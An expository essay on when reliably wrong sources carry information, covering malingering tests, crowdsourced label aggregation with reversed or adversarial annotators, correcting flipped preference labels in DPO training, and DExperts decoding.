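All these arguments begin with someone who is known to be an anti-expert. In his 2007 essay *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such people are extremely rare. Someone who got 99.99% of yes-or-no questions wrong would need evidence as good and reasoning as careful as someone who got 99.99% right, because nobody can avoid the right answer so consistently without detecting it. A person who guesses will get 20 questions in a row wrong only about once in a million attempts. Foolish people don't usually gather evidence or reason that carefully, so their opinions are mostly unrelated to the truth.

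Yudkowsky warned against rejecting an idea because foolish people believe it. *Reversed Stupidity* became a common reference in online debates. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a reply to a later version, quotes his example of flying saucers. Embarrassing believers in flying saucers are evidence against aliens only if such believers would be more common in a world without aliens. Their belief is not evidence if people would believe in flying saucers either way.

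The argument is right that something has to connect the wrong answers to the truth, but that connection can come from the choice of questions rather than from the person answering. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Someone who always gave the first answer that came to mind could get a whole test of such puzzles wrong without knowing anything about the right answers. The test's writer supplied that knowledge by choosing questions on which intuition fails.

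A shared bias can have the same effect on questions of fact. In *Factfulness* (2018), Hans Rosling reported a survey that asked thousands of people in 14 countries 12 questions about matters such as poverty and child vaccination. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would get four right on average, but people got about two. Rosling blamed an overdramatic view of the world, in which most things are bad and getting worse. Reversing people's answers would help only a little. Someone who discarded each person's answer and picked one of the other two at random would be right about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Reversal would also help only on questions where the world is better than people think.

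Misreading the instructions is another easy way to be reliably wrong. A rater who reads a scale upside down can tell good answers from bad ones, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but gives the bad ones higher scores. His argument makes it unlikely that ignorance alone will produce an anti-expert on questions that nobody chose for their difficulty, but it applies much less to competent people who have misunderstood their task.

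### Bad arguments and other people's support

*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* argues that finding out why some people believe a claim can lower one's trust in others who support it. In its example, two Mormon archaeologists publish surprising papers on the same day. One claims that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first claim. The second paper therefore deserves more attention, because its author probably had new evidence. If many Mormons turned out to have a religious reason to believe the claim about Zulus too, the second paper would deserve less attention.

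Suppose the claim about Zulus had a 1% chance of being true before anyone published, and that an unbiased archaeologist would be 20 times as likely to publish such a paper if the claim were true as if it were false. The paper then raises the probability to about 17%. If the religious motive reduces that factor to 2, the paper raises the probability only to about 2%. If archaeologists with this motive would publish the paper whether or not the claim was true, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 1%.

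It can't go below 1% for this reason, a point conceded in the reply. Discovering a bias can cancel the support that someone's testimony seemed to give, but it doesn't turn that testimony into evidence against the claim. Testimony counts against a claim only if people assert the claim more often when it is false than when it is true, as a pathological liar might.

One commenter on the reply noted a related case in which the probability does fall further. If many people have been strongly motivated to find evidence for a claim and have found very little, there is probably little to find. Suppose a long search would have an 80% chance of finding good evidence if the claim were true, and a 10% chance of finding something that looked equally good if it were false. A search that found nothing would then reduce a probability of 10% to about 2.4%. The evidence against the claim is the failed search,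 not the searchers' belief in it.

### Wrong answers that reveal knowledge

Psychologists apply Yudkowsky's point that consistent error requires knowledge when they test people who may be feigning memory loss. In a forced-choice test, the examiner shows the person a series of pictures, then pairs each one with a new picture and asks which of the two the person saw before. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right by guessing. Someone who remembers the pictures but wants to seem impaired may choose the wrong one more often than guessing would produce. Loren Pankratz and colleagues used forced-choice testing in the 1970s to detect feigned deafness, and Pankratz later adapted it to memory.

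Examiners usually treat a score as below chance if someone who was guessing would do that badly less than 5% of the time. With 50 pairs, that means 18 or fewer right answers, which a guesser has a 3.2% chance of getting. Under influential criteria that Slick, Sherman and Iverson published in 1999, such a score is evidence of definite malingering if the person also has something to gain from seeming impaired. A guesser who takes several tests is more likely to get such a score at least once. With three separate 50-pair tests, the chance is 9.4%.

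The test misses most people who exaggerate moderately. The table shows how often someone would score 18 or less if they recognised every picture but deliberately chose the wrong one on a random share of the pairs.

| Share answered wrongly on purpose | Chance of scoring 18 or less out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 40% | less than 0.1% |

A person who gets half the answers wrong on purpose scores about the same as someone who is guessing. Most people suspected of feigning memory loss don't score significantly below chance, so a score near 50% doesn't show that the loss is genuine.

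Examiners therefore also use a much higher threshold. The Test of Memory Malingering, which Tom Tombaugh published in 1996, has 50 drawings that even many people with brain injuries recognise easily. A score below 45 on the second trial suggests that the person isn't trying properly. This threshold catches many more people but is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because someone can score 40 through fatigue, inattention or severe impairment. Only a score below chance shows that the person probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

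Even that conclusion depends on what counts as chance. Investigators sometimes use forced-choice questions about a crime with suspects who say they can't remember it. If the false answers sound more plausible than the true ones, people who know nothing about the crime will also score below 50%. If they choose the true answer 40% of the time, about a third of them would get 18 or fewer out of 50 right and wrongly seem to be hiding something. Investigators can guard against this by first testing the questions on people who know nothing about the case.

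A low score doesn't show a motive either. Someone who thought the task was to point to the new picture would get nearly everything wrong while trying to answer honestly. The examiner can often settle this by explaining the task again and repeating the test.

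## Experiments with wrong annotators in crowds

Paid crowds are convenient for testing these ideas because researchers can collect many people's answers to questions they already know the answers to, and hide the correct answers from the method being tested. Some methods give a systematically wrong annotator negative weight, which reverses that annotator's votes. Others shrink the weight towards zero or drop the annotator.

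### Learning whom to reverse

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, built a model called GLAD that gives each annotator an ability, α, and each image an easiness, β. The probability that the annotator labels the image correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

An annotator with an ability (α) of 0 is guessing, and one with a negative ability tends to reverse the labels. An annotator with an α of 1 is right 88% of the time on an easy image with a β of 2, and 52% of the time on a hard one with a β of 0.1. An annotator with an α of −1 is right 12% and 48% of the time on the same images, so annotators who reverse labels are wrong most often on easy images.

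The model fits the labels equally well with every sign reversed, so it needs an assumption about direction. Whitehill and colleagues assume that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 1. This gives each annotator a 16% chance of having a negative ability before any labels are seen.

Twenty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk tried to pick out Duchenne smiles, in which the muscles around the eyes contract, from 160 photographs. Two certified experts supplied the true labels. GLAD got 125 photographs right (78%) and a majority vote got 115 (72%). Answering "not Duchenne" every time would have got 102 right (64%).

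Whitehill and colleagues then added simulated annotators whose labels tended to be the opposite of the truth. The accuracy of the majority vote fell steeply, while GLAD's fell much less because it reversed the added labels. But the simulated annotators supplied at most 750 labels, 17% of the total, so the real workers still determined which labels GLAD treated as reversed.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, use a simpler procedure. Workers start with random weights that average 1. The program adds up the weighted answers to each task, raises the weight of workers who agree with the others' totals, lowers the weight of those who disagree, and repeats. A worker who keeps disagreeing can end up with a negative weight.

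In their analysis, the quality of a crowd is the average of (2p − 1)² over its workers, where p is a worker's accuracy, so workers who are usually wrong also add to it. The guarantee requires that workers be right more than half the time on average. A user who knows that their average accuracy is below half can run the same procedure and reverse its final answers.

Karger and colleagues simulated a crowd in which 30% of the workers were always right and the rest guessed. Their method overtook the majority vote once each task had five answers. The simulated crowd contained no reversed workers, so the gain came entirely from giving less weight to the guessers. In a real test, 28 Mechanical Turk workers compared colours in 50 tasks, and the method overtook the majority vote at about eight answers per task. With too few answers, repeating the procedure made its results worse.

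Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, tested larger numbers of reversed annotators. They used 75 mammograms that three doctors had read and 1,057 passages from medical records. To these they added simulated annotators who gave the wrong label with a chosen probability. They scored all annotators by how hard their labels were to predict from everyone else's. Annotators who were wrong half the time scored worst, while those nearly always wrong scored about as well as those nearly always right. The model's accuracy dropped considerably only when a large share of the added annotators consistently gave the wrong label.

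### Removing annotators instead

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, remove only the annotators who guess. Their program fits the Dawid–Skene model with an added assumption that pulls every annotator's J towards 0, and drops annotators whose labels give too little evidence that their J differs from 0. It keeps annotators with a strongly negative J and counts their labels in reverse.

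| Task | Annotators removed | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Dawid–Skene with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling two species of blue bird apart | 11 of 39 | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 12 of 164 | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Putting two events in order | 3 of 76 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Judging whether a headline is positive or negative | 1 of 38 | 80% | 86% | 86% |

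Almost all of the improvement over the majority vote came from weighting the annotators, and removing some of them added a point at most. But removal also lets a requester stop paying people who guess.

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, look for workers who often disagree with the rest. In one version of their method, the workers who said yes to a disputed task split a penalty of 1 equally, and those who said no split another penalty of 1. If nine workers say yes and one says no, the dissenter gets a penalty of 1 and the others get one ninth each. A second version gives each penalty to a single worker and spreads the penalties as evenly as possible. The table shows the accuracy of two voting methods before and after this second version removed up to ten workers.

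| Data set | Majority vote | After removal | Dawid–Skene | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 91.9% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| Order of two events | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Relevance of documents, first set | 74.3% | 80.5% | 70.2% | 81.2% |
| Relevance of documents, second set | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| Positive or negative tweets | 69.6% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 71.7% |

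These figures overstate the benefit of removing workers, because Jagabathula and colleagues tried removing between one and ten and reported whichever number gave the best match to the true labels. The largest gains, on the first set of documents, are also less impressive because about 83% of those documents were relevant. A worker who said "relevant" every time would have scored higher than every figure in that row.

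Learned weights can also fail badly. On the sentence task, the method of Karger and colleagues was right only 49.7% of the time, while a majority vote was right 91.9% of the time. They designed the method for crowds in which everyone labels the same number of items, but some workers in this data set labelled far more than others. Adjusting for the number of labels raised its accuracy to 91.3%, and removing ten workers without that adjustment raised it to 91.6%.

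### Annotators who work together

The answers of a single annotator who is wrong 90% of the time are easy to reverse, but when a group gives the same wrong answers, their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation. Traganitis and Giannakis added simulated groups of adversaries to six real data sets. In one attack, the adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on 90% of the items and the right answer on the rest. The majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model lost accuracy after only a few adversaries were added. An earlier method designed for adversaries did better than both until about half the annotators were adversaries.

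Traganitis and Giannakis's own method, which splits the crowd into two groups, was again the most accurate for most proportions of adversaries when one annotator was known to be honest. It combines the adversaries' labels into a single set and treats that set as one more annotator, so a large group of colluders counts only once. The Dawid–Skene model can then reverse that annotator's labels instead of discarding them.

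Adversaries who attack only a few items are harder to detect. In simulations, 30% of the annotators were adversaries who behaved like honest workers on the items they weren't attacking. The program found them when they attacked many items, but when they attacked only a few, it put everyone in the same group and detected none of them.

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, show that a program can estimate workers' error rates even if almost half of them collude perfectly. Some damage is still unavoidable, because the labels alone can't distinguish an honest worker from an adversary who always gives the opposite answer. Jagabathula and colleagues extend this argument to crowds, showing that even if each task has five labels from perfectly reliable workers, 100 adversaries can leave at least ten tasks on which no voting method does better than guessing.

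### How common reversed annotators are

The reversed annotators in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how often requesters meet real ones. Evidence from real crowds suggests that carelessness and bias are much more common than reversal. Jagabathula and colleagues examined the workers their method had flagged in the five data sets. They found 22 whose labels were almost unrelated to the truth (J within 0.05 of 0), 15 who had given nearly every item the same label, and six who were accurate on only one kind of item. Some workers may belong to more than one group. The main types they describe don't include workers who consistently reversed the labels.

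Careless workers can at first seem to be systematically giving the opposite of the right answer. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a project that paid Mechanical Turk workers to rate websites for adult content. One worker rated pornographic sites as suitable for a general audience, but had given almost every site that rating. Reversing those ratings would have marked ordinary sites as pornography.

Bad luck can have the same effect when each person labels only a few items. In the sentence data, the median worker labelled 20 items. Someone who guesses on 20 items gets fewer than ten right 41% of the time. If the 12 workers that Raykar and Yu removed had each guessed on 20 items, about five would have scored below one half.

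Paid workers have little reason to reverse their answers on purpose, since this takes as much effort as answering correctly. On public rating sites, however, people may want to promote or attack a product. Jagabathula and colleagues cite evidence of groups that targeted particular products on Amazon. Such a group may rate everything else honestly, so reversing all of its ratings would do more harm than good.

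Honest workers can also reverse their labels by mistake, as when a rater reads a scale upside down. In the bird task, a worker might distinguish the two species perfectly but swap their names. Misunderstandings in real projects are often less consistent. Raykar and Yu quote researchers who asked volunteers to label Irish economic news as positive, negative or irrelevant. One volunteer debated what the question meant and, in the researchers' view, "changed his labeling strategy at least once during the process". His labels ranked low on Raykar and Yu's score, as one would expect if different strategies had partly cancelled out.

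### When most people are wrong

On some questions most of the crowd is wrong, even though the same people do well on others. The psychologist Asher Koriat calls the questions that most people get wrong "consensually wrong". In experiments on word meanings, general knowledge and visual perception, he asked people to choose between two answers and say how confident they were. People who chose the more popular answer were more confident than those who didn't, even when the popular answer was wrong.

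Koriat's explanation is that people draw a few considerations from a largely shared pool, choose the answer that most of them support, and feel confident when the considerations agree. Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool support the wrong answer and each person draws seven. About 87% of people will then choose wrongly, and on average 5.2 of their seven considerations will support their answer. For the 13% who choose correctly, the average will be only 4.3, so they will be less confident.

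In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired up people who had never met and took the answer of whichever partner was more confident on each item. This generally gave better results than the more accurate partner alone, but worse results on items that most people got wrong. Someone who knew which items these were could follow the less confident partner instead, but the confidence ratings don't identify them, because the majority is confident whether it is right or wrong.

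### Asking people to predict the vote

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, identify such items by asking a second question. Each person gives an answer and then predicts how many others will give each answer. The method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

One of their examples is the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say "yes" because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65% of a crowd says "yes". Those who say "yes" expect most others to agree. Many of those who say "no" also expect a large "yes" vote, because they know that the mistake is common. If people predict on average that 76% will say "yes", then "no" gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 24%. This makes "no" the surprisingly popular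 answer, so the method selects it over the majority answer.

The method works without gold answers because people's predictions of the vote allow for both possible answers, only one of which is true. Suppose everyone agrees that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would say yes if it weren't, but they don't know which is the case. Every prediction then lies between 65% and 90%. If both cases seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that people who say yes should predict a yes vote of about 80%, and people who say no about 71%. The actual yes vote is therefore below all the predictions if the claim is false (65%) and above them if it is true (90%).

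The crowd in this example is biased towards yes, but its answers are still positively correlated with the truth. People are 25 percentage points more likely to say yes to a true claim than to a false one, so J is 0.25. If they were more likely to say yes to false claims, the same comparison would select the wrong answer. The method therefore assumes that an answer gets more votes when it is true than it would if it were false, which is a weaker assumption than that the majority is right.

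Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Across all 490 items, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The method depends on good predictions, but people often hedge. If everyone in the Philadelphia example moved their prediction halfway towards 50%, the average would fall from 76% to 63%. The real yes vote of 65% would then be surprisingly popular, and the method would keep the wrong answer. The same thing could happen if the people who knew about Harrisburg assumed that everyone else did too. The method can also get an easy question wrong, for example if 95% of people give the right answer but the average prediction is 97%.

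The "surprisingly popular" method has had a smaller advantage for predictions, where nobody yet knows the answer. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested it on football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other ways of combining predictions when the predictions came from people whose expertise the researchers had measured.

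### Crowds that include AI annotators

Most of these methods need only a set of labels, so they can also combine the answers of AI models. Consensually wrong items are a particular concern with panels of models, because the language models that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues tested were often wrong on the same items.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the idea behind the surprisingly popular method to panels of language models. Their voting rules use both the models' answers and the relationships between them. They report these rules were more accurate than a majority vote on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated AI responses.

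Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider panels in which some members, human or machine, may lie arbitrarily. The user knows roughly how many adversaries there are, but not who they are or which way they will lie, so the user can't simply reverse their reports. To minimise the worst-case average absolute error with k adversaries, the best rule is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. For example, with ten yes-or-no reports, six of them yes, and up to three adversaries, the user drops three yeses and three noes. This leaves three yeses and one no, so the estimated probability of yes is 75%.

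This rule is optimal only if the share of adversaries is below a limit that depends on how informative the honest reports are. Guo and Kong tested their rules on groups of image classifiers that they had trained on different parts of the same data set. The rules did better than majority voting and simple averaging, particularly on squared error, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. On absolute error, majority voting also did well.

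## Experiments that flip preference labels or subtract a bad model

Crowd methods compare several people's answers to the same item, but preference data for language models often contain only one label per pair. Several research teams therefore train a model on all the labels, use it to find the ones that look wrong, and reverse those labels or give them less weight.

### A reward model that corrects its own training data

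In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) flipped labels in two widely used sets of human preferences. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies, and TL;DR has about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels, used it to score the same pairs, and swapped the label wherever the rejected response scored higher. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

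They then trained a small language model with DPO, once on the original labels and once on the corrected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each resulting model with a version trained only on example answers.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| After reversal | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, chance typically shifts the difference between two such win rates by about one percentage point. The gain on HH-RLHF is well above that, but the gain on TL;DR could be due to chance.

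The idea came from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Binghai Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used a vote among several reward models to measure how strongly the data supported each label.

A model can help correct the labels it learned from, even though this is circular, because it learns patterns that many pairs share. Suppose that 100 pairs pose nearly the same choice and 70 of the labels are right. The model learns the majority's answer, so reversing the 30 labels that disagree with it makes all 100 right. If only 30 labels were right, the same procedure would reverse those 30 and make all 100 wrong. If the labels disagreed only because people's tastes differed, it would erase the minority's taste.

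*RLTHF* also used the reversed labels as the correct answers in all its other experiments. These tested a way to reduce human labelling, in which GPT-4o labels every pair and people check only the doubtful ones. The method came close to the accuracy of full human labelling while people labelled only 6–7% of the pairs. However, this accuracy measures agreement with labels that a reward model had already made more predictable. The win rates are better evidence because Claude, the judge, had not learned from the labels, though it may share some of a reward model's biases.

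The same experiments show that a model can correct little without outside help. In one test, the researchers repeated the correction for five rounds with no human labels, and accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. When people labelled about 1% of the full data set in each round, accuracy reached 87.7%.

The method also includes a check on direction. People look at a sample, less than 0.1% of the data, of the labels that the reward model agrees with most. If they disagree with those labels, the user has to rewrite the labelling instructions before going on. This never happened in the experiments.

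### Estimating the chance that each label is flipped

Two earlier corrections to DPO used one error rate for the whole data set and could not identify which labels were wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO), from 2023, treats every label as slightly uncertain. Robust DPO (rDPO), from 2024, corrects the loss for a known share of reversed labels, much as Natarajan and colleagues did for classifiers.

Xu and colleagues turned the model of label errors in *When Human Preferences Flip* into a training method called Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO). It estimates a separate flip probability, e, for each pair. If the language model currently gives the labelled preference a probability of p, ordinary DPO pushes the model towards the label with a strength of 1 − p. FA-DPO changes the strength to

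(1 − p) · (1 − 2e)p / ((1 − 2e)p + e)

When p is one half, the strength is 0.5 for a label that is certainly not flipped, 0.3 for one with a 20% chance of being flipped, and 0 for one with a 50% chance. At an 80% chance it is −0.3, so the pair pushes the model away from the label as hard as a pair with a 20% chance pushes it towards the label.

Training begins with ordinary DPO on the faulty labels, then alternates between improving the estimated flip probabilities and improving the language model. To test the method, Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in two data sets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. They compared the method with cDPO, rDPO and two other variants of DPO. The table shows how often each trained model preferred the better response in test pairs with unreversed labels.

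| Model and data | Labels reversed | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

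The models' responses didn't always improve as much. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and 40% of labels reversed, FA-DPO's responses beat the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the next-best method and 64.4% for DPO.

The researchers did not reverse labels at random, but scored each pair with a formula based on features such as length and reversed every pair above a threshold. All the labels above the threshold were therefore wrong, so FA-DPO did learn to invert feedback in one context while trusting it elsewhere. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a source that is wrong only in some contexts. The test favoured FA-DPO, because it fits the same type of formula as the one that produced the errors. The researchers made the task harder by letting FA-DPO use only the features based on length, but human mistakes may not follow any such formula.

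### What one label per pair can reveal

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how well any method could identify reversed labels. Suppose that the true scores of both responses are known and that a label is as likely to be flipped as not. If one response leads by d points, the best possible guess about whether the label is flipped is wrong with probability

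1 / (1 + e^d)

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The guess can fail because a careful rater sometimes picks the worse of two similar responses, and that choice looks exactly like a flipped label.

| Lead of the better response | Chance of misjudging the label | Mistakes in 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 10,000 |
| 2 points | 12% | about 2,400 |
| 5 points | 0.7% | about 130 |
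| 9.9 points | 0.005% | about 1 |

Finding every flipped label therefore requires leads that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Real responses are often much less than 9.9 points apart, so no method can find all the errors from one label per pair.

Luo and colleagues' own method gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 uses the label as given, 0.5 ignores it, and 0 fully reverses it. After an initial round of DPO, the method lowers the weights of labels the model strongly contradicts, retrains, and repeats. A penalty for lowering weights keeps most of them at exactly 1.

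In simulations where only clear-cut labels were flipped, the method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. The results were less clear with a real language model. Luo and colleagues reversed a random 10–30% of the labels in 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A separate reward model compared its responses with those of a model trained by DPO on the unreversed labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two models did equally well. PLC-DPO, a rival method also from 2026, mixes some of the reversed label into every pair.

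| Method | 0% reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The method didn't invert any labels here, so this result doesn't show that inversion works. It flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. When 10% of the labels were reversed, about three in four flagged labels were correct. Luo and colleagues therefore chose settings that kept every flagged label's weight above one half, which reduces a label's influence without reversing it.

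PLC-DPO did as well even though its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed. Mistakes already in UltraFeedback may explain some of that improvement, but it suggests that part of the benefit comes from making training less confident in general.

### Reliability across several raters

Several labels per pair make it possible to estimate each rater's reliability. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a version of the Dawid–Skene model to 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters in the MultiPref data set. Each rater could prefer either response or call a tie. Their method estimates the most likely true preference for each pair, drops pairs it classifies as ties, and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

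With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. Just dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about raised it to 45.2%. With a Qwen model, the method lowered DPO's win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The biggest change to the data was an increase in ties, from 12% of pairs under simple voting to 29%. Much of the method's effect may therefore come from discarding contested pairs. A few raters had very low reliability scores, but Huang and colleagues attribute most of these scores to having too few labelled pairs for a stable estimate, not to raters reversing their answers.

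They also tried the method on HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters. They created six artificial raters by treating all labels in the same position on the list as one person's. The largest gain there was for SimPO, a variant of DPO, whose win rate on Arena-Hard with the Llama model rose from 6.1% to 26.1%. That was still below the 36.9% the model scored before any of this training.

### Why none of these methods handles a wrong majority

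These experiments deliberately reversed at most 40% of the labels. Nobody knows the true share of errors in the human data that Huang and colleagues used, and the 20–25% in *RLTHF* is a reward model's estimate. So none of the experiments shows what happens when more than half the labels are known to be wrong.

The mathematics suggests that most of the methods would fail if most labels were wrong. As in the Dawid–Skene model, the data fit equally well whether most labels are right or most are wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that their program settles on the version in which most labels are right only because it penalizes treating labels as unreliable and starts from ordinary DPO. If 70% of labels were wrong, it would tend to treat the correct 30% as unreliable. A user who knew that most labels were wrong could reverse every label before using any of these methods, or enter an error rate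 of 70% in rDPO, which would have the same effect.

Even a minority of wrong labels can mislead the methods if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the longer response is more accurate in 80% of pairs, and raters always pick the longer one. The 20% of labels that are wrong also fit the rule "longer is better", so a model that learns this rule can't tell them apart from the correct ones. Luo and colleagues describe this type of failure and note that if their method starts in the wrong direction, it stays near it.

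### What real errors in human ratings look like

Random reversal is convenient for experiments, but people make other kinds of mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared ratings by the same person on nearly identical items and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. They found that 20% of these comparisons were inconsistent in PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with chatbots, and 36% in PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful various requests are.

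One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Inverting ratings like these would be useless, because they would be just as inconsistent afterward.

In 392 cases, a PluriHarms rater scored two similar requests, one of which should have been rated more harmful. Raters scored the less harmful request as more harmful by over 15 points in only 31 of these cases (7.9%). The cases came from just four pairs of requests, but they suggest that raters are usually right about which of two requests is worse, even when their scores vary.

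Raters with above-average inconsistency were also more lenient, rating requests 13 points less harmful on average than the others did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

This doesn't mean that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong, because removing raters at random would also change some close votes, and a person who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent without being right. The scale may explain part of the pattern, since ratings near the top have less room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

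If the lenient raters are wrong, their error is a bias towards "not harmful" rather than a reversed signal. Lowering the threshold for "harmful" would correct it, but inverting their labels would not.

### Learning from wrong answers

A developer may have no correct answers to train on. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested whether a model can learn from wrong answers ranked by how wrong they are. For example, if the shortest route between two points has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11.

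Researchers collected answers from three language models to four kinds of question, removed the correct ones, and had AI judges rank the rest. The best method used GPT-4o to score each answer from 0 to 5 and kept only the pairs with the largest differences in score. Its rankings were right 70.9% of the time. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers.

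Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the versions tested, and by 7.0 in the best one. On the shortest-route questions it rose from 14.2% to as much as 30.3%. Pairs of a right and a wrong answer helped more where they were available, with an average gain of 13.4 points over three of the tasks.

Although every answer in the training data is wrong, the preferences mostly favor the less wrong answers, so this is not inversion. The model learns what makes an answer better and can sometimes produce better answers than any it saw in training. Reversing the preferences would teach it to prefer the worse answers.

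Surprisingly, the quality of the rankings had almost no correlation (0.002) with the gains in accuracy across all the tasks, although better rankings did help when the model wrote biographies. Part of the improvement may therefore come from some other effect of the training.

GPT-3.5's rankings are weak evidence of a judge worth inverting. It correctly ranked only 26% of pairs of GPT-4o's wrong answers to a set of knowledge puzzles, and 20% of the pairs with the largest differences in score. But these percentages match counts of only 14 out of 53 pairs and 2 out of 10. Many of the pairs probably came from the same few questions, and the scoring appears to count some ties as errors.

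### Subtracting an anti-expert

Bad text can also be useful after training, while a model is writing. The best-known method, *DExperts* (2021) by Alisa Liu and colleagues, combines three language models: the base model to be improved, an expert trained on good text, and an anti-expert trained on bad text. To reduce toxic language, for example, they trained the expert on harmless online comments and the anti-expert on toxic ones.

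At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score, z, and the word's probability is proportional to exp(z). DExperts replaces the base model's score with

z(base) + α · [z(expert) − z(anti-expert)]

where α sets the strength of the correction. This multiplies the base model's probability for each word by (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A word becomes less likely if the anti-expert favours it more than the expert does.

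In the original experiments with GPT-2, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from about 52% to 13%.

The following example shows why this works better than doing the opposite of the anti-expert, which means making each word's probability inversely proportional to its probability under the anti-expert. A model has to complete the sentence "My neighbours are ...", and α is 1.

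| Next word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Opposite of anti-expert | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 50% | 60% | 20% | 4.5% | 75.4% |
| noisy | 30% | 30% | 20% | 4.5% | 22.6% |
| idiots | 19% | 9% | 59% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Tuesday | 1% | 1% | 1% | 89.5% | 0.5% |

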